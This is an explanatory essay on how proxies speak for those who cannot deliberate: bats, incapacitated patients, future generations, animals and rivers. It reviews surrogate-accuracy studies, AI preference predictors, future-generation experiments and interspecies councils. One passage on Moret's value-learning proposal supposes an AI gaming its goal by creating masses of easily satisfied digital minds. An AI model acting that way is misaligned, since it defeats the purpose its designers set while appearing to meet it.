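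Request C is a roof repair with severity 7 and cost 4, and an ecologist rates its harm to the bats at 6 out of 10. Its score is 7 − 2 − 6b, or 5 − 6b, where b is the weight given to harm to the bats. Request B from the earlier example scores 4 and harms no bats, so C goes first only if b is below 1/6. The ecologist can correct the harm rating after another survey. The tenants, most of whom have homes that need repairing, have to choose b themselves because no survey can determine what it should be.

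Changing the formula may also be the wrong way to deal with this. The best answer could be to repair the roof in October, after the young bats have flown, but the program ranks requests and has no field for the season. As with the faulty boilers, someone has to question how the problem was defined. A tenant affected by the timing would have raised it immediately, but the bats depend on a participant who knows when they breed and mentions it.

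A guardian with a veto can force the council to propose another plan. That is more power than most participants in the AI exercises had, but the guardian's agreement to the new plan still isn't the bats' consent. If the guardian is careless, only other people can discover this and replace them.

### Two standards for deciding on someone's behalf

Medicine and law have two main standards for making decisions on behalf of people who can't make their own. Under substituted judgment, a proxy tries to choose what the person would have chosen, much as a delegate does. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what would be best for the person, as a trustee does.

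Substituted judgment needs evidence of past wishes, so it fits adults who have lost their capacity to decide. Suppose a tenant with advanced dementia used to say that he would never leave his flat, even for a week of repairs. A proxy applying this standard would ask for the repairs to be done while he stayed there. But he may now find the drilling terrifying and be happy at a day centre. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the person's earlier wishes should generally take priority, while the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued for putting their present interests first.

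Infants, future people and animals have left no past wishes of this kind, so their proxies have to use the best-interests standard. Applying it requires a theory of welfare, an account of what makes a life go well. Welfare might depend only on pleasant and unpleasant feelings, on whether individuals get what they want, or on a list of goods such as health, company and the freedom to behave naturally. The choice of theory can change which repair is best. A heated artificial roost might keep the bats comfortable but stop them from moving between roofs as they normally would, which would matter much more if natural behavior is a good in itself than if only feelings count.

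The best-interests standard fits ecosystems badly because they don't feel or want anything. A proxy can try to keep a river clean or a wood full of species, but first has to decide which condition counts as good for the ecosystem.

Parties who can't deliberate still differ in how much control they have over a proxy.

| Party | Standard that fits | Could they have chosen the proxy? | Can they correct the proxy later? |
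|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with advanced dementia | Substituted judgment, if there is good evidence of past wishes | Yes, before losing capacity | No |
| Infant | Best interests | No | Yes, after growing up |
| Future generation | Best interests | No | They can judge the decision, but often too late to change it |
| Animal | Best interests | No | Only through behaviour that somebody has to interpret |
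| Ecosystem | Neither fits well | No | No |

A child or adult who can deliberate with support isn't in the table because the council should ask them.

Proxies for future people must also decide how much to count harm that happens later. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity, depending partly on how researchers measured them. At 3% a year, £1,000 of damage to a roof in 50 years counts as about £228 today. At −6% it counts as about £22,000, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. A council that asked today's tenants to speak for the tenants of the 2070s could get very different answers depending on how it asked.

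### Three choices that come before any deliberation

Baum thinks anyone who wants an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI or to a vote, because someone has to decide who votes and how before the first vote. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

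For the council, standing means deciding whether bats count at all, and measurement means choosing a survey of the roofs, a guardian's opinion or a mixture of the two. Aggregation is hard because if each bat counted as much as a tenant, a colony of 200 would outweigh a meeting of 20, and someone who favoured the bats could give them more weight by putting up more bat boxes. Baum considers much uglier forms of this manipulation in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, in which people change who makes up a society through fertility policy or even genocide.

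The political theorist Robert Goodin suggests a way to represent nature's interests without counting bats. The Lancaster University notes quote his 1996 argument that nature's interests may deserve votes of their own but that only people can vote. He hopes that enough people with enough political influence will come to take nature's interests as their own. Deliberation is supposed to help because people have to defend their reasons in public. A tenant who privately prefers the cheapest repair would find it harder to argue in front of others that young bats should die to save £200.

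Goodin later proposed "democratic deliberation within", in which people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about and ask what those others would say about a proposal. This works best for people whose words we can check. My neighbour can correct me if I wrongly imagine what she would say, but a bat can't, and I have to supply both its experience and its opinion.

Some evidence supports Goodin's hope. *The Deliberative Democratic Inclusion of Future Generations* uses findings on mini-publics, randomly selected groups of citizens who consider a public issue, to argue that deliberation improves the standing of future generations. *Inclusive deliberation for future-regarding governance* argues that specific designs are likely to help people consider future interests. *Animal Rights and the Deliberative Turn in Democratic Theory* (2019) argues that disputes over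 whether activism is compatible with deliberation have hidden how useful deliberation could be to animal advocates.

But people can come to care about a party and still be wrong about it. A tenant who claims the bats will easily find another roof has given a respectable public reason, which will stand unless someone present knows it is false. And a tenant who knows exactly what the bats need may still vote to keep her own bedroom dry.

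Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka want animals to have a political status that doesn't depend on human sympathy. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should be citizens and that wild animals should have a kind of sovereignty over where they live. Animals that live among people without being domesticated, such as urban foxes, would be "denizens", with a secure right to stay but not all the rights and duties of citizens. Bats in a roof seem to be denizens in this sense.

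Donaldson and Kymlicka also argue that domesticated animals can participate in politics. Like some people with severe intellectual disabilities, they can show what they want to someone who knows them well and can interpret it for others. This is quite plausible for a tenant's dog. When the dog refuses to use the new lift, its owner, who has lived with it for years, can tell whether it is afraid or stubborn. The bats have no such companion, so although their status as denizens could protect their place in the roof, it would do little to give them a say in the repair formula.

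### Putting animals directly into an AI's values

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret thinks human concern is too weak a protection for animals if an AI becomes far more capable than people. He starts from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI would try to do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to consider. The proposal directly counts only what humans want, so animals would benefit only as far as those better-informed humans cared about them.

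Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive whose company built it. Few of us would accept that risk, even though those people might come to care about everyone else after enough reflection. Moret thinks animals would face a greater risk if the AI extrapolated only human wishes, since people tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and already cause enormous suffering to farmed animals for the pleasure of eating them. He would therefore have the AI extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including possible digital minds.

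Existing guidelines on AI ethics give his worry some support. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites analyses that found only 16% to 26% of guidelines explicitly address non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. Those that do mostly value these things for their usefulness to people. Since the count includes guidelines that mention only sustainability, even fewer are likely to treat animals as mattering for their own sake.

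AI researchers have raised two objections to including animals. Stuart Russell suggested that human preferences already include animals' well-being, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that gives animals more weight than people do. Yudkowsky thought that including animals would unfairly favour the people who happen to care about them. Moret replies that animals have their own claim to be heard because the AI will affect them, whether or not the people in power recognise that claim. This answers the charge of unfairness well, but it leaves open how a developer could get the public to accept the result.

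If the AI aimed to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions, it could cheat by creating huge numbers of digital minds that are easy to please. Moret would have it serve only the beings that exist at each moment, including new ones once they exist. Existing beings would then decide which beings come into existence next. This prevents the AI from cheating in that way, but the AI would take a badly designed creature's interests into account only after somebody had made it.

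Moret also considers whether the AI might adopt predators' violent wishes. He answers that victims would far outnumber predators and that their wish to avoid suffering would be stronger. His answer depends on an aggregation rule that counts both numbers and strength of feeling, so he has made Baum's third choice as well as the first.

The harder problem is measuring what an animal would want. The AI would build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, and see what preferences resulted. Moret admits that we have no idea what such preferences would look like. The method is a kind of substituted judgment, but the squirrel never made the judgments that substituted judgment relies on. If the result is strange, nobody can ask the squirrel whether the model is right, so the designers who decided how to "improve" the model are still acting as proxies.

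Moret doubts whether anyone should try this in practice. An AI that set out to value digital minds might create many of them and then fail to detect their suffering. Pushing for the scheme could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He argues that the scheme would be better than the human-only version if it worked as intended.

### A proxy that nobody can correct

All these approaches leave people to interpret what the absent party needs. *Can Democracy Hear the More-Than-Human? (2025)* finds a tension in multispecies democracy, whose supporters reject human-centred ideas of politics but rely on humans to express what other species want. Democracy also needs participants to justify their claims to each other and revise the rules they share, which animals can't do.

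This creates a serious problem for working in rounds. A tenant who corrects a draft may bring the next version closer to what she wants, but proxies for the bats who correct each other bring it closer to what the proxies want. Suppose three proxies start with values for b of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, trust each other equally and settle on the average, 0.3. Request C then scores 3.2 and waits behind B. For the same bats, a different panel might start at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 and settle on 0.1, which gives C a score of 4.4 and sends the roofers in first. An organiser who stopped when the answers settled would think either panel had finished.

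One option is to appoint rival proxies who have different knowledge and different reasons to care. An animal rights advocate may want to protect every bat, while an ecologist may accept the loss of one colony if the species is thriving. Their disagreement exposes a value judgement that a single guardian could have made without telling anyone. The proxies should write down their reasons before hearing each other's, so that the first confident speaker doesn't decide the outcome.

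But rival spokespeople can overlook the same thing, and people who volunteer to speak for wildlife may give too little thought to other people. O'Neill describes efforts to remove 6,000 tribal people from Nagarhole National Park in India because they competed with tigers for game. A panel of conservationists could have debated the tigers' needs for years without hearing from anyone who would lose a home. People who are harmed by measures to protect animals can speak for themselves and need their own seats in the deliberation.

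Outside evidence is a better check on factual mistakes. Before a repair, the council could make the proxies publish a prediction, such as that at least 80 of 100 bats will return next summer. If only 20 return, the proxies have to explain why and change the plan in the next round, even if they all still agree. The count can show that the proxies misjudged the effect of the new tiles, but not whether they chose the right value for b. This check is also much less help to future generations, since nobody can count how many people in 2080 are happy with a decision before making it.

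Legal duties address some of the questions that evidence leaves open. In the UK, for example, damaging or destroying a bat roost without a licence is generally a criminal offence, even if the bats are away. A duty like this sets a minimum that the proxies and tenants can't bargain away, and a court outside the group can enforce it. Some countries have gone further and appointed legal guardians for rivers. Some organisers have also experimented with interspecies councils, in which people speak for other species.

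People also write the laws, so the same objection applies to laws. Legislators may protect bats and ignore rats for reasons that have nothing to do with either animal's welfare. But a law doesn't change each time a small group reaches a new agreement. The council's tenants could still debate whether a leaking roof should wait until October, but their vote alone couldn't authorize sealing it in June.

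## Evidence on speaking for those who cannot

The bats' guardian could be badly wrong without anyone at the meeting noticing. To measure how often proxies are wrong, researchers need some evidence of what the represented party wants. In medicine, they can get it by asking people what treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide, and separately asking the relatives who would decide for them to predict the answers. Comparing the answers with the predictions shows directly how often the relatives are wrong.

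### How often relatives guess right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review that pooled 16 such studies, covering 151 imagined situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide for a patient. In one situation, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops, and the surrogate predicts the answer. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

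Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors did worse than either. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates would do worse in a real hospital, where they have to take in medical facts while grieving.

A surrogate can also have a high accuracy figure while knowing little about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs considered stroke treatments. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment.

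| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "wants it" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "refuses it" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96%, but a stranger who predicted that every patient would want the drug would have been right about 195. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

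kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "wants it" in 97.5% of cases. By chance alone, their answers would match in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. They matched in 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

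This is a problem for proxies in general. A council can find out what most tenants think by asking some of them. It needs a proxy for a tenant in hospital mainly because he might want something different, and the stroke study suggests that proxies are poor at noticing such differences.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the surrogate with a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above the overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule and the surrogates may have made different mistakes, so combining them might be more accurate than using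 either alone.

This evidence also doesn't settle who should decide. Some patients may prefer to have a daughter decide for them even when she misjudges their wishes and a formula would predict them correctly, just as many people in the agent experiment preferred taking part to being accurately represented.

### Does talking beforehand help?

The evidence that discussion teaches surrogates what patients want is surprisingly weak. Shalowitz and colleagues found that explicitly discussing a patient's preferences didn't improve surrogates' predictions. According to the research summarised in *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. That could do harm, because a surrogate who admits to not knowing may look for more evidence.

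Studies of dementia are less consistent. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of them about how well surrogates predict a patient's wishes. Median accuracy was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate in two of the studies, but not in two others. Families who talk about death may differ in other ways from families who don't, so these comparisons can't show whether the discussions affected accuracy.

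In an experiment with 14 pairs, 100% of the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard the condition described. The sample is too small to rely on, but the result fits the experience of mental health experts writing rules for a chatbot, who were helped more by sample conversations than by general discussion of principles.

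*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Even a surrogate who once knew all of a patient's preferences could therefore be wrong about them a few years later.

One way to deal with this is to let people correct their proxy for as long as they can. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes 15 people who each spent five rounds of scenarios training an AI agent to make care decisions for them. Nine changed at least one stated preference. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered two settings from 5 to 1: how much pain and how much cost to accept in exchange for treatment. The participant had come to see resuscitation as a burden that would only prolong life. Preferences about lifestyle stayed the same, while those about pain, cost and the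 goals of care changed more.

As in the food-rescue study, a working model of people's own views gave them something specific to disagree with. But a participant who is happy with the agent today can't test how it will handle decisions after they lose capacity.

### Programs that predict a patient's wishes

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version of the population rule, which would use surveys to predict what a patient wants from characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and so doesn't respect the choices he himself would have made. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their own answer to this objection, which is to train a language model on the patient's own data to act as a kind of psychological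 twin.

Two of the sceptics, Starke and Jox, thought it overly optimistic to expect such a system soon, but later helped to build something close to it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

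Language models can do about as well from examples of a person's choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 each patient's choices between 28 pairs of cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost to the patient. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The 50 patients were synthetic, but were generated from real patients' choices.

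| Who or what made the prediction | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, 16 studies | Mostly life-saving treatment | 68% |
| Surrogates, selected scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| Simple population rule, same scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
| Best Swiss model | Resuscitation | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | Choices between cancer treatments | 70.5% |

Only the two results on the selected scenarios can be compared directly, because the others come from different people answering different questions. As the stroke study shows, 70% might also be impressive when a question divides people evenly but poor when most people agree.

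In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic objection to personalised predictors. If a patient's emails and messages contain good evidence of what she wanted, her doctors can read it directly, in context. Without such evidence, the model will still produce something that sounds like her, but at best it will be relying on what people in general want. A defender could answer that the evidence may be spread over thousands of messages, none of which means much alone. That answer is plausible for a patient's general values, but it helps less with a treatment she never mentioned, where the model's fluency could mislead her family into thinking they had heard from her.

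Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm a prediction of a patient's wishes when a family needs one, because the patient can't answer. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she thinks. Researchers can only test a predictor on people who still have capacity and assume it works similarly for those who don't. Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion from two of their critics that the program draft a patient's written instructions while she can still edit them. The prediction would then be a draft in a round of deliberation, and the patient could reject it.

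*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual part, what the patient would have decided, and a moral part, the claim that others ought to follow that decision. These studies measure only the factual part. Even a perfect predictor would not settle whether a tenant who once refused to leave his flat should stay there now that the drilling frightens him.

### Giving the future a seat at the table

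The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has proposed that someone in today's meetings should represent the people who will live with the result. He calls these representatives imaginary future generations. *Negotiating with the Future* describes a laboratory experiment in which groups of three each represented one generation in a sequence. Each group had ten minutes to discuss two options. One paid the group more but permanently reduced what later groups could earn, while the other paid less and left their earnings unaffected.

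Groups of three chose between two payments, and taking the larger one lowered both amounts for every later group. For example, if a group took $36 instead of $27, both amounts fell by $9, so the next group chose between $27 and $18. If every group took the larger payment, the money would soon run out. The smaller, sustainable payment was chosen by 28% of groups without a representative of the future and 60% of groups in which one member spoke for later generations.

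Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, review the research that followed. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, analysed what groups said to each other and found that those with a representative deliberated more and better. They talked more about how to respond to what earlier generations had done, and about reasons for and against considering later ones. Groups held back because their successors might not continue the goodwill, which would waste their own sacrifice.

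One person can also speak for both the present and the next generation. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had participants first imagine being the next generation and say what they would ask of the present one, then return to their own generation and choose. Each participant considered 36 situations that differed in how earlier players had behaved and how long the money would last, without knowing which one was real and would determine the payments. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made participants 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

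The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations had a significant effect on people in rural areas but little on people in cities. In another study, imaginary future generations didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether these worked on current air pollution or long-run climate change.

Kuo and colleagues tested the idea on a real policy question in an online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. A randomly chosen half first answered five open questions that helped them imagine future generations and take on their role. Everyone then compared four possible carbon taxes with the existing policy, which subsidises renewable energy and includes no tax. The exercise raised the probability of choosing a tax by 11%. Respondents' answers had no financial consequences for them, though, and some may have guessed what the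 researchers hoped to see.

All these studies measure how much influence a proxy has. Only the game can also show whether the proxy speaks accurately, because the researchers decided in advance that more money was better for later groups. A member of the next group could point to her smaller payment as proof that an earlier representative had failed her. The people of 2080 may want things that a Taiwanese survey respondent, or a tenant speaking for the council's future tenants, would never think of, and no evidence available today could show that the proxy was wrong about what they will value.

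### Speaking as a river or a duck

The social entrepreneur Phoebe Tickell created the Interspecies Council in 2021, drawing on an older role-playing exercise associated with the environmental activist Joanna Macy. Participedia's *Interspecies Council*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of public participation, describes a typical session, which lasts half a day.

1. Choose the roles. Organisers usually consult an ecologist about which species, or entities such as soil, are relevant to the decision.
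2. Brief. About a week ahead, participants receive a short introduction to the policy and to the being they will represent. The briefing on yellow rattle, a grassland plant, explains that it depends on poor soil and suffers from intensive farming. Some participants also take a walk and try to imagine how their species would experience the place.
3. Take on the role. After a quiet exercise, people introduce themselves as a tufted duck or a reed warbler, for instance, and leave out their own names and jobs.
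4. Speak in turn. Sitting in a circle, they say how a proposal would affect them and what they need in order to flourish.
5. Discuss in smaller groups. Still in role, they consider questions such as who should govern the land and how to manage it.
6. Sum up. Facilitators report the main themes, and participants step out of their roles.

The council doesn't vote or rank options. The organisers may later translate what people said into policy language, which gives them the same sort of control over the result as the researchers who edited the students' rules on AI.

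The best-known council concerned the River Roding, in east London and Essex. It brought together 24 people with professional or community links to the river and contributed to exploratory work at Defra, the UK's environment department. At the time, Policy Lab, a government team, was looking for new ways to make decisions about fresh water. A later council with more than 35 participants responded to Defra's plans for land use.

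According to participants, organisers and their partners, the exercise made participants more aware of how species depend on each other and led some to question their professional habits. The organisers' page, Interspecies Council's *Bringing the voice of nature into decision-making*, calls the method "evidence-based", but Participedia found no publicly available independent evaluation. Participedia's entry isn't fully independent either, since its writer had represented yellow rattle in a council, though she did not help design the method or run the session.

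Evidence could disprove some of what participants say. If a person speaking for yellow rattle asked for more fertiliser, for example, a field trial could show that they were mistaken about the plant. But participants don't need any knowledge of ecology, and facilitators encourage them to listen rather than debate, so a false claim could easily go unchallenged. Participedia warns that listeners may give such claims more authority than they deserve. Only another person's opinion can contradict a claim about what a river feels, or what it would accept in exchange for a flood barrier.

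Representatives must do more in the Micro-Parliament of Biodiversity, a French project described in *More-than-human governance experiments in Europe* (Chwalisz and Reid, 2024). Its members are volunteers and people chosen by lottery. Each member is assigned a species and goes outdoors to research and document it. The members then write proposals and decide on them with politicians and officials. Fieldwork at least gives members a chance to correct their assumptions about the species, for example by finding no newts in a pond they thought newts used.

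DemocracyNext has announced plans for two experiments with the University of Sydney that should provide better evidence. One will involve planning for climate adaptation in Australia, and the other will involve a citizens' assembly on climate or biodiversity in Europe in 2026 or 2027. The two organisations intend to evaluate how different ways of including other species affect the participants, the process and the decisions. To learn whether the proxies were right, they would also have to track what happened to the species.

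### A river with two representatives

Role-players represent others only for an afternoon, but some rivers have permanent representatives. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person. Two people speak for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. They have to uphold values set out in the Act, including the river's role in sustaining the communities around it and the bond between the tribes and the river.

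With a permanent office, someone remains responsible after the meeting and can learn from earlier decisions, which solves a problem the council's tenants had with the bats' guardian. The two nominations also make it harder for one side to choose a representative who suits it. Written values give other people a standard to hold the representatives to, though people wrote those values. Because a river has no wishes, no test could show that the representatives had misreported what it wanted, though water tests could show that a decision they supported had made the river dirtier.

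Chwalisz and Reid count about 400 natural entities with legal standing outside Europe and only one in Europe, the Mar Menor lagoon in Spain. They note that such laws always separate the holder of a right from the people with the power to use it. If those people don't enforce the right, it does little to protect the entity that holds it.

### Asking the animal

Unlike rivers, animals can sometimes show researchers what they prefer. In a preference test, a researcher lets an animal choose between options, such as two kinds of floor, and records where it goes or how long it stays.

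One early test showed that distinguished proxies had misjudged the preferences of the hens they spoke for. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages because it thought the wire would be uncomfortable to stand on. When Hughes and Black later let hens choose between floors, the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended. Discussion among the committee members probably would not have revealed this.

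A choice shows which option the animal prefers but not how much it cares. To measure that, researchers make the preferred option harder to reach, for example by adding weight to a door the animal must push open. If the animal works as hard to reach a nest as it does to reach food when hungry, the nest probably matters a great deal to it.

The tests have limits. Hens that chose the fine wire might have preferred straw if it had been offered. An animal may avoid something good because it is unfamiliar, and may choose food that will make it ill. Researchers also still have to decide whether an animal's life goes well when it gets what it wants, so they can use the tests to correct a factual mistake but not to settle which theory of welfare is right.

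Wild animals are much harder to study because many of the best measures depend on behaviour in a controlled setting. Beaulieu (2023) sampled research from three animal-welfare journals and five conservation journals, and found that only 6% of the welfare studies examined wild animals and only 1% of the conservation studies used a term related to welfare. Researchers can analyse droppings for hormones or record calls without disturbing an animal much, but these measures mostly show how aroused it is. They are less useful for determining whether the arousal is pleasant, so a frightened bat and an excited one may produce similar results.

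Some advocates for wild animals therefore treat valid measurement of welfare as one of three preconditions for helping them on a large scale. The other two are the technical ability to intervene and the support of the people who would have to cooperate. Without measurement, nobody can tell how urgent a problem is or whether an attempt to solve it worked. People also need to know what causes good or bad welfare so they can predict side effects. If the council puts up boxes that attract more bats, the bats will eat more insects. Whether that matters depends on whether insects can suffer, which scientists don't yet know.

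The council's formula subtracts b × harm from a repair's score, so the council needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, on a scale it can compare with days without a working toilet. To choose between two roosts for the same bats, it only needs to know which is better for them. A preference test can help with that choice, but the tenants would still have to choose b themselves.

### An AI koala at the planning meeting

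Researchers have started to ask whether an AI system could speak for other species. For *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 15 human-computer interaction researchers. They first discussed how to represent a species in bushfire planning, without using any technology. Two of the three groups chose a gum tree and suggested indirect methods, such as simulating how it burns. The third chose a platypus and preferred to tell the story of one animal's day.

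Each group then spent 10 to 15 minutes talking to an AI agent that spoke as a koala. The researchers had written its instructions after interviewing specialists. They also showed the groups a version with a body, which one researcher viewed through a headset while the others watched on a screen.

The participants found it hard to accept the agent as a koala, partly because it had an American accent and tended to lecture. It was always listening, so people hesitated to speak while it was answering and talked less to each other. Several thought it could teach people about koalas but wouldn't argue on their behalf. They suggested that an advocate would ask questions and challenge people's assumptions. Others doubted that one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone for all the species in a fire.

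Participants also asked where the agent got its information and how anyone could check it. An ecologist could check its claims about which trees koalas eat but not its claims about what koalas deserve, and it would make more of the latter if it were better at advocacy, as some participants wanted. The workshop gathered researchers' views of the agent and included nobody who plans for bushfires, so it can't show how an AI koala would affect a real plan. Tran and colleagues have begun a further study with practitioners.

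Language models influence how people treat animals when they answer questions about pest control or farming. AnimalHarmBench, a test that Kanepajs and colleagues published in 2025, gives models thousands of questions about animals and has other language models judge whether the answers risk causing harm. A developer can use it to check whether a new model is more careless about animals than the last one. But people decided what counts as harm, and the judging models were trained on human writing. If the designers and the judging models share a mistake about what hens like, a model that repeats it will score well.

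Researchers could test an AI proxy for hens more directly, the way they test a patient's relatives. They could have it predict which of two new floors the hens will choose and how hard the hens will work to reach it, then compare those predictions with what the hens do.
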